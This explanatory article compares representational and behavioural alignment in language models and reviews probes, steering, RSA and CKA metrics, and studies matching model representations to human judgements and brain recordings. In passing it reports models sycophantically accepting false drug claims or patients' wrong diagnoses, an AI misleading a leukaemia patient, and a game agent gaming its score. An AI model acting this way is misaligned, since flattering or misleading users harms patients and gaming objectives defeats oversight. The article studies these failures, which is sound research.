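# Representational and behavioural alignment in large language models

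## What does it mean to align representations rather than behaviour?

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act as people want, or as is good for people. Developers can align a large language model by training its behaviour, meaning the text it produces and the actions it takes, or by working on its representations, the internal vectors of numbers from which it computes its outputs. Researchers call the second approach representational alignment, and they use the term for two different aims: making a model's representations resemble people's, and making them meet a requirement that people have specified.

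### How a language model turns text into vectors

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any sequence of tokens it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the steps for the transformer, the standard design. The model first replaces each token with a vector, in large models a list of several thousand numbers, from a table fixed during training. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step transforms the result. Both steps add their output to the vector that was already there. If $h_\ell$ is the vector at some position after layer $\ell$, then

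$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The numbers in these vectors are the model's activations, and the pattern of activations for an input is the model's representation of that input. The model produces one vector for every token at every layer, so a researcher who wants "the representation of aspirin" has to choose a layer and a token, or average several vectors.

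After the last layer, $L$, comes the readout, the part that turns a representation into an output. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives it in one line:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

Here LN rescales the final vector, the matrix $W_U$ converts it into one score per vocabulary token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Everything in the output therefore comes from the final vector, but the activations of a middle layer can contain information that has little or no effect on the scores.

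### Directions, probes and cosine similarity

A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations along which the concept varies. Ferrando and colleagues give an example from word2vec, an older method of turning words into vectors. Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the difference to the vector for "France" gives a result close to the vector for "Paris". The difference acts as a direction for "capital of".

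Researchers often look for a direction in a language model by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. For sentiment, they run positive and negative sentences through the model, record the activation vectors at one layer, train the probe to tell the two sets apart, and test it on new sentences. A linear probe separates the sets with a flat boundary, and the sentiment direction is perpendicular to it. A simpler method uses the difference between the two sets' average vectors as the direction.

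A good score on such a test shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it in its predictions, as Ferrando and colleagues stress. A flexible enough probe may have learned the task by itself. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention such as steering, in which researchers add or remove a direction while the model runs and observe the output. Replacing $h$ with $h - \alpha u$, where $u$ is the sentiment direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength, is enough to produce text of the opposite sentiment.

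Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). For $u = (3, 4)$ and $v = (4, 3)$ it is 24/25, or 0.96. The meaning of a high value depends on where the vectors came from. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) reports average cosine similarities above 0.75 between physicians' answers to medical questions and the answers of several language models, and describes this as strong conceptual alignment. But the vectors came from a separate text-embedding model that took the finished answers as input, so the figure measures the similarity of the outputs and provides no information about the language models' activations.

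### How developers train a model

Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters so that it assigns high probability to the token that comes next in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but is not yet a good assistant. Instruction tuning continues the training on examples of instructions paired with good responses. Preference training then uses judgements of which of two or more outputs is better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's judgements and train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

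The score used to train the model in each of these stages depends only on outputs. Training changes the representations, since the outputs come from them, but it usually sets no target for them.

### Behavioural alignment

Behavioural alignment is agreement between a model's outputs or actions and a human standard, judged without looking inside the model. The standard may be what people do or what people want, and the two can differ. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites a finding that post-trained models predict people's opinions far worse than base models do. When developers talk about aligning a chatbot, they nearly always mean aligning it with what people want.

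Good behaviour reveals little about a model's internals, because two models with different representations and different readouts can give identical outputs. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, compare this to quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same sorted list by very different procedures. A difference in behaviour is more informative because it implies that the models differ in their representations, their readouts, or both.

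### Two things called representational alignment

Cognitive scientists mostly use "representational alignment" for a comparison, which Muttenthaler and colleagues define as the degree to which two or more systems agree in their internal representations. When one system is a language model and the other is a person, the goal is a human-similar representation, in which items lie near or far from one another as they do for people. Researchers can't observe a person's representations directly, so they infer them from judgements. In a triplet task, people choose which of two items is more similar to a third, or which of three is the odd one out. Researchers combine many such answers into a map of which concepts lie close together. In *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths describe making the comparison by showing both systems the same items,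 tabulating how similar each pair is for each system, and comparing the tables. Researchers can use several formal measures for the last step. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) applies the idea to language models and scores separately whether a model makes the same choices as people and whether the distances between its activations fit those choices.

Many safety researchers use representational alignment to mean that a model's representations encode, or do not encode, a concept that people have named. Honesty is the usual example. The activations must carry information about whether a statement is true, given the information the model has, and the outputs must depend on what the activations encode. The representations do not have to resemble those in the human mind.

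This requirement is harder to check than it sounds. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier work which found that pretrained models encode a simple notion of truth along a direction, and that intervening on this direction nudges them towards true completions. But "truth" here means roughly consistency with most of the training data, and the models' outputs sometimes disagree with it. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) presents a more sceptical view. When activations were corrupted layer by layer, its experiments showed that correct answers and false answers built on learned associations came from nearly the same internal process. On that evidence, a probe labelled "truth" may instead be detecting whether the model is recalling stored knowledge.

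When a specification forbids a concept, a model can avoid every prohibited output and still represent the concept in its activations. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) therefore treats good behaviour and internal suppression as partly separable objectives.

### The example of a medical assistant

Suppose a hospital has an assistant that answers medical questions correctly. The table shows what each standard would require of the assistant, and how it could meet that standard but fail the other two.

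| Standard | What it requires | How it could hold alone |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural alignment | Answers that competent doctors judge correct and appropriate | The answers are right because of cues in the wording of the questions. Diseases lie in an order no clinician would recognise, and no representation of truth affects the output. |
| Human-similar representation | Diseases near or far from one another as they are for clinicians: angina close to heart attack, both far from eczema | The layout matches, but the readout favours whatever diagnosis the patient proposes. |
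| Specified representation (honesty) | Activations that encode whether a statement is true on the model's information, and outputs that depend on this | The model outputs only what its activations mark as true, but much of that is medically wrong, and the layout of diseases is alien. |

These cases are constructed, but real models show parts of the pattern. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, now old, that could match the brand names of drugs to their generic names almost perfectly. The researchers then made requests that assumed a difference between the two, like "Tell me why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol". GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied in all 50 cases. When the prompt gave permission to refuse and a cue to recall the facts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 94% of the requests for the right reason. So the models had access to the information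 but did not answer in line with it by default. The experiment examined only prompts and outputs, so it doesn't show whether the models' activations encoded the equivalence while they wrote the false text.

Newer models do better, though the problem remains. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, gave nine models 1,391 cases and had a simulated patient insist on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any clinical information. On average, the models switched their leading diagnosis to the patient's in 23.2% of conversations. When the patient's belief was a plausible alternative, the rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. For an invented disease, the rates fell to 0% and 2.8%. A hospital that tested only single questions would have missed these switches because of a weakness in its test, as well as the weakness in the models.

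Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, searched the activations of 11 open models for directions corresponding to 17 broad disease categories, and found such directions in every model. They used 8,617 hospital discharge notes, sorted into the categories by the diagnoses that trained coders had recorded. In the Qwen family, the best single feature separated notes in a category from other notes with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The features responded much less to a bare disease name than to a full note, and almost never to text about sport or food. Steering along the directions produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases in the Qwen models. In a blinded comparison, clinicians tended to prefer the answers with stronger activation of these features, with 76% agreement where the gap in activation was largest.

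That is evidence for specified representations, because people named the categories and the researchers tested both whether the models encode them and whether steering them changes the outputs. It is not evidence for human-similar representations, which would require comparing the models' distances between categories with the distances clinicians would give. Steering shows that a direction can affect an output, but not that ordinary answers depend on that direction. Researchers can test this by removing it.

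### Whose needs, and which?

Aligning a model's behaviour and specifying its representations both require first deciding what the model should serve. "Human needs" might mean what people ask for, what they prefer, or what is good for them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) shows how much these differ.

A system may follow instructions too literally. For example, an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race. Following the intention behind an instruction avoids this, but the intention can be based on a mistake, as when a patient does not know that acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same drug.

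The preferences people reveal through their choices have the advantage of being observable. Gabriel's practical objections are that many different sets of goals would explain the same choices, and that choices provide little information about rare situations such as emergencies. The moral objections are that people prefer things that harm them, that some preferences are malicious, and that people who have had few opportunities may learn to want little. Asking what a person would prefer if rational and well informed removes some errors, but a fully informed person could still have harmful goals. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that developers nevertheless rely heavily on preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes treating preferences as evidence of people's values rather than as the target of alignment.

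People agree rather more about what serves a person's interests, such as health, security and autonomy. But those interests can still conflict with what others are owed (stealing may be in someone's interest), so Gabriel ultimately favours moral principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair.

In medicine, the choice of alignment target can determine whether a patient lives or dies, because a system can agree with patients and please them while seriously harming them. Manoranjan and colleagues recount the case of Joe Riley, a man with leukaemia whom an AI system wrongly convinced in 2025 that he had a rare complication. He refused the treatment his oncologist recommended, even after two other doctors had contradicted the AI, and accepted it only when it was too late.

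Developers who work on representations still have to make this choice. For a medical assistant, they must decide whether the concept to encode and use is what the patient asked for, what the patient would like to hear, or what would help. The method may also limit their options. Gabriel doubts that engineers can perfect a technique first and then add any values they like, since reinforcement learning, which maximises a numerical reward, suits some moral theories better than others. Probes are probably also biased, towards concepts for which people can supply labelled examples.

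### A divided field

Reis and La Cava (2025), in *Towards Integrated Alignment*, describe alignment research as deeply split between behavioural and representational work, with little communication between the two communities. They support this mostly by citing other reviews, which describe separate terminologies and groups that overlook each other's results. One practical cause, they argue, is that many developers of leading models do not release the weights, so outside researchers can study only inputs and outputs.

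In their account, behavioural approaches treat the model as a black box. Their great advantage is that they directly measure whether outputs meet practical expectations, and they work on closed models. But human feedback is noisy, inconsistent and expensive, and a model may behave well on the inputs its developers tried and badly on others. Behavioural methods also give little insight into causes, and they are poorly suited to detecting deception because a deceptive model's outputs are themselves misleading.

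Representational approaches examine a model's activations to check whether they match what people expect and prefer. Reis and La Cava see complexity as the main drawback, because nobody can examine every activation pattern of a large model under every condition. Single neurons often help represent several concepts, and many representations span several layers. A direction found on one set of inputs may fail on another. The methods mostly detect concepts that researchers already know to look for, and some of those concepts have little bearing on how well the model does its task.

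The two lists are fair, but the camps overlap more than the word "split" suggests, because researchers who steer a model judge the result by its outputs. Reis and La Cava themselves want to combine the approaches. They use "representational alignment" to mean that a model's internals satisfy human expectations and preferences, which is the specified kind. Yet one of their examples, that "bicycle" should produce activations closer to those for "unicycle" than to those for "giraffe", tests similarity, as cognitive scientists do. A model could pass that test for every object without encoding anything about honesty.

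## How closely do language models' representations match people's?

Researchers measure how well a model's representations match people's by making thousands of comparisons, such as whether the model places "bicycle" nearer to "unicycle" than to "giraffe", and combining them into a score. The scores are good for common words, where the activations of even a small language model can agree with the majority of people about as often as a typical person does. The match is much poorer for abstract concepts, and the evidence for moral concepts is limited. Every score depends on what researchers choose to compare and how they compare it.

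### The parts of a comparison

Muttenthaler and colleagues break most studies of this kind into five components:

- **Data:** the items that researchers present, such as words or images.
- **Systems:** the two things under comparison, here people and a language model.
- **Measurements:** what researchers record from each system. From people they may take similarity judgements or brain scans, and from a model its activations or its answers.
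- **Embeddings:** the representations that researchers reconstruct from the measurements, for example by placing words in a space so that the distances fit people's judgements. Some studies skip this step and use the measurements directly.
- **Alignment function:** the formula that turns the two sets of embeddings into one number.

In one of their examples, researchers showed monkeys and humans the same images and recorded activity in the same region of the brain, using electrodes in the monkeys and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) in the humans. They then correlated the distances between responses to different images in one species with those in the other. The method doesn't require matching neurons, so it can also compare language models with humans.

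The framework also separates three objectives. Researchers may want to measure alignment, to bridge two systems by mapping their representations into a shared space, or to increase alignment by changing one system, for example by training a model on human similarity judgements. The evidence below comes from measuring alignment.

### How to compute a score

The simplest alignment function counts how often a model and people agree on a triplet task. Suppose a model represented words with only two numbers each: cat = (1, 0), rat = (0.9, 0.3) and meow = (0.6, 0.8). The cosine similarity of "cat" and "rat" is 0.9/0.949, or 0.95, and that of "cat" and "meow" is 0.60, so when asked which word is closer to "cat", this model picks "rat". In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, which is named after this triplet, most people chose "meow" and every pretrained model in the study chose "rat". Neither answer is wrong, because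 "closer" could mean that two things are of the same kind, like a cat and a rat, or that people associate them, like a cat and a meow.

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, uses the distances between all pairs of items. It came from neuroscience, and it has three steps:

1. For each system, compute the distance between every two items. For a model this is often one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors.
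2. List the distances from both systems in the same order, counting each pair once.
3. Correlate the two lists, usually by rank, so that only the order of the distances matters.

If $D^{M}$ holds the model's distances, $D^{P}$ holds people's, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation, then

$$\mathrm{RSA} = \rho\big(D^{M}_{ij},\, D^{P}_{ij}\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i<j$$

Suppose that people's judgements put the three words on a line, with "meow" at 0, "cat" at 1 and "rat" at 4.

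| Pair | Model's distance | People's distance |
|---|---|---|
| cat–rat | 0.05 (nearest) | 3 (middle) |
| rat–meow | 0.18 (middle) | 4 (farthest) |
| cat–meow | 0.40 (farthest) | 1 (nearest) |

The rank correlation is −0.5, so the model's layout runs somewhat against people's.

Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, starts from inner products instead of distances. Put the model's vectors in the rows of a matrix $X$ and people's in the rows of $Y$, one row per item, and subtract the average row from each matrix. Then compute $K = XX^{\top}$ and $L = YY^{\top}$. The entry $K_{ij}$ is the inner product of items $i$ and $j$ in the model, and $L_{ij}$ is the same for people. The score is

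$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

This is the cosine similarity of the two tables, treated as long vectors. It runs from 0 to 1, and rotating all the vectors or rescaling them by the same amount doesn't change it. For the three words it is 0.16, while RSA gives −0.5, partly because linear CKA can't be negative. The two measures are still closely related. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) (*Spectral Analysis*) cites work showing that RSA becomes equivalent to CKA once it includes an extra centring step.

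Both methods discard the original coordinates and keep only the relations between items. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) explain in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that the comparison would otherwise be impossible, because no single dimension of a transformer has a counterpart in another network or in a brain.

Other measures first fit a mapping between the two systems. Procrustes analysis rotates, shifts and rescales one set of points to bring it as close as possible to the other, and the score reflects the distance that remains. Regression is more flexible, because it can give some of a model's dimensions a large weight and ignore others. Muttenthaler and colleagues illustrate how regression differs from RSA with two systems that carry the same two signals. One devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and the other does the reverse. The systems would score as identical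 under regression, because each signal can be recovered from either one, but as very dissimilar under RSA, because signal A dominates the distances in one and signal B in the other. A good regression score therefore shows that the same information is available in both systems, while a good RSA score shows that the items have a similar layout.

### Everyday words

*Cat, Rat, Meow* compared 32 openly available models with people on 2,539 word triplets, each made up of an anchor word and two other words. 1,322 people had judged which of the two words was more similar to the anchor, with at least 17 answers per triplet, and the researchers took the majority's choice as the human answer. At each layer of each model, they checked which of the two words had the higher cosine similarity to the anchor. They also asked the instruction-tuned models the question in words. For some of the models, the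 table gives the share of triplets on which each model agreed with the majority. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Model | Activations before instruction tuning | Activations after | Answers in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Minitron-4B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
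| Gemma2-9B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| OpenELM-450M | 0.82 | 0.81 | no valid answers |
| Average person | – | – | 0.82 |

The activations of most of these models come close to the human average, and size makes little difference. OpenELM-450M, one of the smallest, had the best score of any model before instruction tuning. But a model can fail to use the information in its activations when it answers in words. Qwen-2.5-0.5B, with half a billion parameters, did slightly worse than chance when asked, although the layout of its activations would have given the majority's answer 80% of the time.

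Two details make the result less impressive than it looks. The figure of 0.82 is how often one person agrees with the majority, so a model can exceed it, and would score 1 if it always predicted the majority. The activation scores also come from each model's best layer, which the researchers identified using the same triplets they scored it on, and this slightly favours the models.

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, asked what makes some models more human-like than others. They gave 77 open models the triplet task with 128 concrete objects, such as "lion", "banjo" and "car", and collected 35,000 judgements from each model. They used each model's judgements to build a 30-dimensional map of the objects, then used Procrustes analysis to compare it with a map derived from 4.7 million judgements by 12,340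 people. The models' maps explained between roughly a tenth and a half of the variance in the human map.

The researchers looked at each ingredient alone and then in a statistical model that held the others constant.

| Ingredient | Alone | With the others held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | better match | strongest predictor (+0.13) |
| Width of the feed-forward layers | r = 0.40 | +0.049 |
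| Length of the activation vectors | r = 0.54 | +0.048 |
| Maximum length of input | r = 0.35 | +0.042 |
| Number of attention heads | r = 0.52 | −0.045 |
| Number of parameters | r = 0.45 | no clear effect |
| Amount of training text | r = 0.33 | no clear effect |
| Training on images as well as text | no effect | −0.102 |

The result for images is surprising, given how much people learn about objects by seeing them, but few models in the set were trained on images. The models also differed in many undocumented ways, so these correlations may not be causal.

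A more basic reservation is that Studdiford and colleagues inferred the models' representations from their answers and did not examine activations. This was sensible, because nobody knows which layer of a model ought to correspond to human knowledge, and giving people and models much the same test makes the comparison fairer. But a model that is bad at answering questions will then seem to have poor representations. Qwen-2.5-0.5B would look far less human-like by this method than its activations are, and base models should be underrated most. Some of the apparent benefit of instruction tuning is therefore probably that it makes models better at taking the test. That can't explain all of the benefit, because *Cat, Rat, Meow* found gains of 0.1 to 0.2 in the activations of the Minitron and Qwen models.

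Studies that use ratings also find a partial match. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared people's and models' ratings of words on ten dimensions of meaning. GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were all closer to people than GPT-3.5 was, but animacy stood out most from the other dimensions in the models' ratings, whereas space did in people's. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' ratings of sentences correlated well with people's, mostly between 0.60 and 0.90 for Gemma and Mistral. The correlations were substantially lower when the researchers used RSA to compare the pattern of similarities between sentences, which shows that a model can rate individual sentences much as people do without relating them to one another in the same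 way.

### Abstract concepts

Abstract concepts such as justice are harder cases than lions and banjos, which people can point to and largely agree about. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) repeated two experiments from cognitive science on 21 models, including leading models of early 2026. In the larger experiment, people or models see an abstract noun and list four properties or situations they associate with it. For "art", a person might mention a painting or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the responses into four categories: sensory and motor experience, emotions and other internal states, social content, and mere verbal association. They then checked whether people and models drew on the same categories for the same words, across 293 nouns.

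The models matched people only weakly. The best model had an average correlation of 0.38 with people, GPT-5.4 had 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.26, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two independent groups of people. The models produced far more verbal associations than people did and far fewer emotions and internal states. Larger models were no closer to people, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people. A language model sorted most of the responses, but the correlations barely changed when two of the researchers re-sorted a sample by hand.

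Models match people more closely when they rate words on a given dimension than when they list properties themselves. In another experiment, models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.87, and larger models did better. On the 93 words common to both tasks, models reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing properties, so the choice of words doesn't explain the difference.

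These results all come from the models' answers, so Chlapanis and colleagues also examined the activations inside two Gemma 3 models. They used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For most dimensions, the best-matching feature correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, even though the researchers recorded it when the model was about to list properties. Choosing the best of many features probably inflates these correlations, but they still suggest that the models encode sensory and emotional aspects of abstract words and make little use of them unless asked.

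Post-training has a different effect here than it does for concrete objects. Base models matched the properties people listed moderately better than instruction-tuned models did. The comparison is imperfect because the base models needed worked examples to do the task, which may have influenced what they listed. Still, the result suggests that post-training can bring a model closer to people on one set of concepts and further from them on another.

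### Moral concepts and words for values

Researchers who study moral concepts in language models often start from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory in which moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the first five in the activations of 14 models. They computed a direction for each foundation from short moral scenarios, then tested whether it separated Reddit posts that people had labelled with that foundation from a baseline of violations of ordinary social norms.

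All five directions did so in all seven base models, so the distinctions arise before any post-training. AUC values were above 0.55 throughout, so the separation may be only just above chance in the weakest cases. Steering along the directions moved the models' answers to a moral questionnaire as expected in 68 of 70 cases.

Yu and colleagues describe this as agreement with human moral perception. Like the directions for disease categories, the result is mainly evidence of specified representations. For the representations to be human-similar, the concepts would also have to be arranged relative to one another as they are in people. The theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, form one cluster and that loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind groups, form another.

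*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested the prediction on open models with one to seven billion parameters. The directions for the six foundations were distinct but related, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The two predicted clusters did not appear, and the most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which belong to different groups. However, the test had almost no statistical power, because six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways. Even a perfect result would have given a p-value of 0.10, above the usual threshold for significance. It is still unknown whether models arrange moral concepts as people do.

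Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, took the simpler approach of listing the nearest neighbours of three value words. The closest neighbours of "dignity" were sensible ("decency", "honor" and "esteem"), but "superiority" and "arrogance" were also among the nearest 25. "Farness" was closer to "fairness" (cosine similarity 0.67) than "rightful" or "justness" were. The nearest neighbour of "well-being" was the misspelling "wellfare", with "welfare" several places lower. These vectors evidently reflect spelling as well as meaning.

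The researchers give this as one reason why chatbots of the time could define dignity correctly but miss threats to it. When they described a rich family whose two servants had to take turns standing in for a missing canopy pole, ChatGPT and Copilot simply proposed a rota. The neighbour lists only weakly support that explanation, because they came from a separate text-embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, rather than a chatbot's activations, and the words had no context. The researchers also collected no human judgements of which words lie close to "dignity", so they could not compare the model's layout with a human one.

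### Brain recordings

Brain activity, like judgements, provides indirect evidence about people's representations. In a typical study, volunteers listen to a story in a brain scanner, and researchers give the same text to a language model. They then fit a regression that predicts the activity at each point in the brain from the model's activations, and test it on a held-out part of the story. Many studies, almost all of them using English, have found that these predictions are well above chance and that the model's middle layers usually predict best.

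*Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used brain scans of 112 people who listened to about 100 minutes of *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. Because brain scans are noisy, the researchers divided each correlation by a noise ceiling, the best score they estimated any model could reach, based on how similarly different listeners responded. LLaMA-2-7B, which learned mostly from English text, scored 0.85 of the ceiling for English listeners, 0.70 for French and 0.50 for Chinese. Baichuan2-7B, which has the same architecture and size but a little over half of its training text in Chinese, scored 0.85 for Chinese listeners, 0.59 for English and 0.54 for French. This suggests that LLaMA-2-7B's higher score for English listeners was not due to their brains being easier to match. XLM-R, a multilingual model, scored between 0.81 and 0.83 for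 all three groups.

The data for each language came from a different laboratory, so comparisons between groups of listeners are risky. The reversal still holds because it appears within groups. For the same Chinese listeners, one model scores 0.85 and the other 0.50. Guo and colleagues also report that the match weakens as the grammatical distance between languages grows, but three languages are too few to establish that.

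A model that "matches people" may mainly match speakers of the language it learned from. Before the adjustment for noise, LLaMA-2-7B's correlation for English was 0.21, which is about 5% of the variance in the recordings. Because these studies use regression, they show that a model's activations contain information that helps predict brain activity, but not that the model and the brain arrange that information in the same way.

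### How similar models are to one another

If models trained on different data all arrived at the same layout, that might be because the layout reflects the world, and people might share it too. The "Platonic representation hypothesis" is the idea that models converge as they improve. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, tested it on 16 models using sentences from the web. RSA over all pairs of sentences gave an average of about 0.53 between models. When they weighted the calculation towards close neighbours, the average fell to about 0.10 at the finest scale, where each neighbourhood held 0.5% of the sentences.

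Models therefore agree about the broad arrangement, such as which sentences concern sport and which concern cooking, but agree much less about which sentences within a region are closest. Agreement was also lower, at 0.33, among sentences that shared a grammatical form but differed in content. A set of randomly chosen words or sentences consists mostly of pairs that are far apart, so a high score when comparing models with people on such a set can hide disagreement about fine distinctions. A medical assistant depends on these, because distinguishing angina from heartburn is harder and more important than distinguishing it from eczema.

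The study included no human data, so it leaves open whether people's representations have the same layout that the models share. Chlapanis and colleagues found that, for abstract words, models share a pattern that people do not. Those models learned from overlapping text and went through similar post-training, which would be enough to produce a common pattern that has little to do with the structure of the world.

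### What the scores miss

The choice of test items can shift a result by more than the difference being measured. Khaous and Wisniewski showed this for speech models using an independent standard, the acoustic arrangement of vowels, which phoneticians can measure directly from a recording. They measured how much better trained speech models captured this arrangement than simple acoustic features did. The difference averaged 0.05, but using a different set of the same number of vowels shifted it by 0.15. Adding more vowels had almost no effect, so a larger test would not have solved the problem. The ranking of models held up under these changes, but comparisons between languages did not. Nobody has run the same check on word meanings, which have no independent standard, and there is no obvious reason to expect the problem to be smaller there.

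Their results also show why a score means little without a baseline. Trained speech models had a typical RSA score of 0.90, while a model trained only on images scored 0.33. Networks with the same design as the speech models but random weights scored 0.50, which a reader might mistake for moderate success without knowing that the networks were untrained.

Researchers who use activations must also choose a layer. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, agreement with people rose fairly steadily through most of OpenELM-1.1B but had two separate peaks in Gemma2-2B, so a fixed rule such as "use the middle layer" would not compare the two models fairly. The layer that best matched the brain recordings came about two layers later for Chinese than for English. Guo and colleagues attribute up to 60% of that shift to the tokenizer splitting Chinese words into more tokens, which is unrelated to how people understand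 the story.

The choice of measure adds further uncertainty. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) cites a comparison across many models in which regression, RSA and CKA scores correlated at only 0.64 to 0.73, so a model that ranks high on one measure can rank noticeably lower on another. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) describes a bias that pushes CKA towards its maximum when there are few items and many dimensions. This is a real danger here because language models have thousands of dimensions and human judgements are expensive to collect. Muttenthaler and colleagues also list several ways of estimating CKA that can give quite different results. The measures do sometimes agree. Studdiford and colleagues found that Procrustes, CKA and RSA scores were highly correlated across their 77 models, which makes their ranking of models more credible.

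These studies usually compare models with an average of people's judgements. A majority vote treats a triplet on which 9 of 17 people agreed the same as one on which all 17 agreed. *Cat, Rat, Meow* tested whether a model's preference was less clear-cut where people were divided. The correlation was below 0.4 for every model, and larger models did no better. A model can choose the majority's answer as often as a typical person does and still give little indication of how many people would disagree. The average may not describe any particular person, either. Clinicians and patients arrange diseases differently, and speakers of different languages group words differently, so a model that matched one group exactly could not also match the other exactly.

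## Does a match in representations bring a match in behaviour?

A match in representations neither guarantees a match in behaviour nor is necessary for one, because behaviour also depends on how the model turns its representations into outputs. But representations do influence how a model generalises from what it learns next, so a model whose representations are similar to those of humans may need less feedback to learn what people value. Experiments support this fairly well for simple learning algorithms but only weakly for language models.

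### The readout argument

Suppose $h$ is a model's representation of an input, and the readout is a matrix $W$ that turns it into scores, $y = Wh$. Choose any invertible matrix $Q$, meaning one whose effect another matrix, $Q^{-1}$, can undo. Change every representation to $h' = Qh$ and the readout to $W' = WQ^{-1}$. The scores stay the same:

$$W'h' = WQ^{-1}Qh = Wh$$

A tiny model could represent heart attack as (1, 0), eczema as (0, 1) and angina as (1, 1). With a readout of (1, 1), it scores each condition by adding the two numbers. If we multiply the first coordinate of each representation by 10 and change the readout to (0.1, 1), the scores stay the same.

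| Disease | Original vector | Score | Stretched vector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | (1, 0) | 1 | (10, 0) | 1 |
| Eczema | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Angina | (1, 1) | 2 | (10, 1) | 2 |

In the original model, angina is equally close to heart attack and eczema, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each. In the stretched model, it is almost identical to heart attack (0.995) and far from eczema (0.10). A clinician would recognise only the stretched layout, but no test of the scores could distinguish the two models. Real transformers could change in this way because the rescaling step before the readout normally includes a learned multiplier for each coordinate. The same applies to middle layers if later layers can compensate for the change.

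So models can behave identically without matching representations. Models with matching representations can also behave differently if their readouts differ. For example, the readout (1, −1) gives the original vectors scores of 1, −1 and 0. A difference in behaviour implies a difference inside the models, but it doesn't show whether that difference is in the representations, the readouts or both.

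Equal behaviour on a test is also weak evidence of equal behaviour elsewhere. The stretch preserves the score for every possible input, but researchers can check only some inputs. If the vectors had a third coordinate that was zero for every disease in the test, two models could weight it differently in the readout and still get identical test results. They could then disagree about a disease for which it wasn't zero.

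### How much freedom the outputs leave

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every optimal solution for a simple network that multiplies its input by one matrix to get a hidden representation, then multiplies that by a second matrix to get its output. The hidden representations can vary widely among these solutions. For a task that involved placing items in a hierarchy, they found an optimal solution whose hidden vectors form the shape of an elephant when plotted. They then took a nonlinear network that recognised handwritten digits and rearranged its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing the label it gave to any training image.

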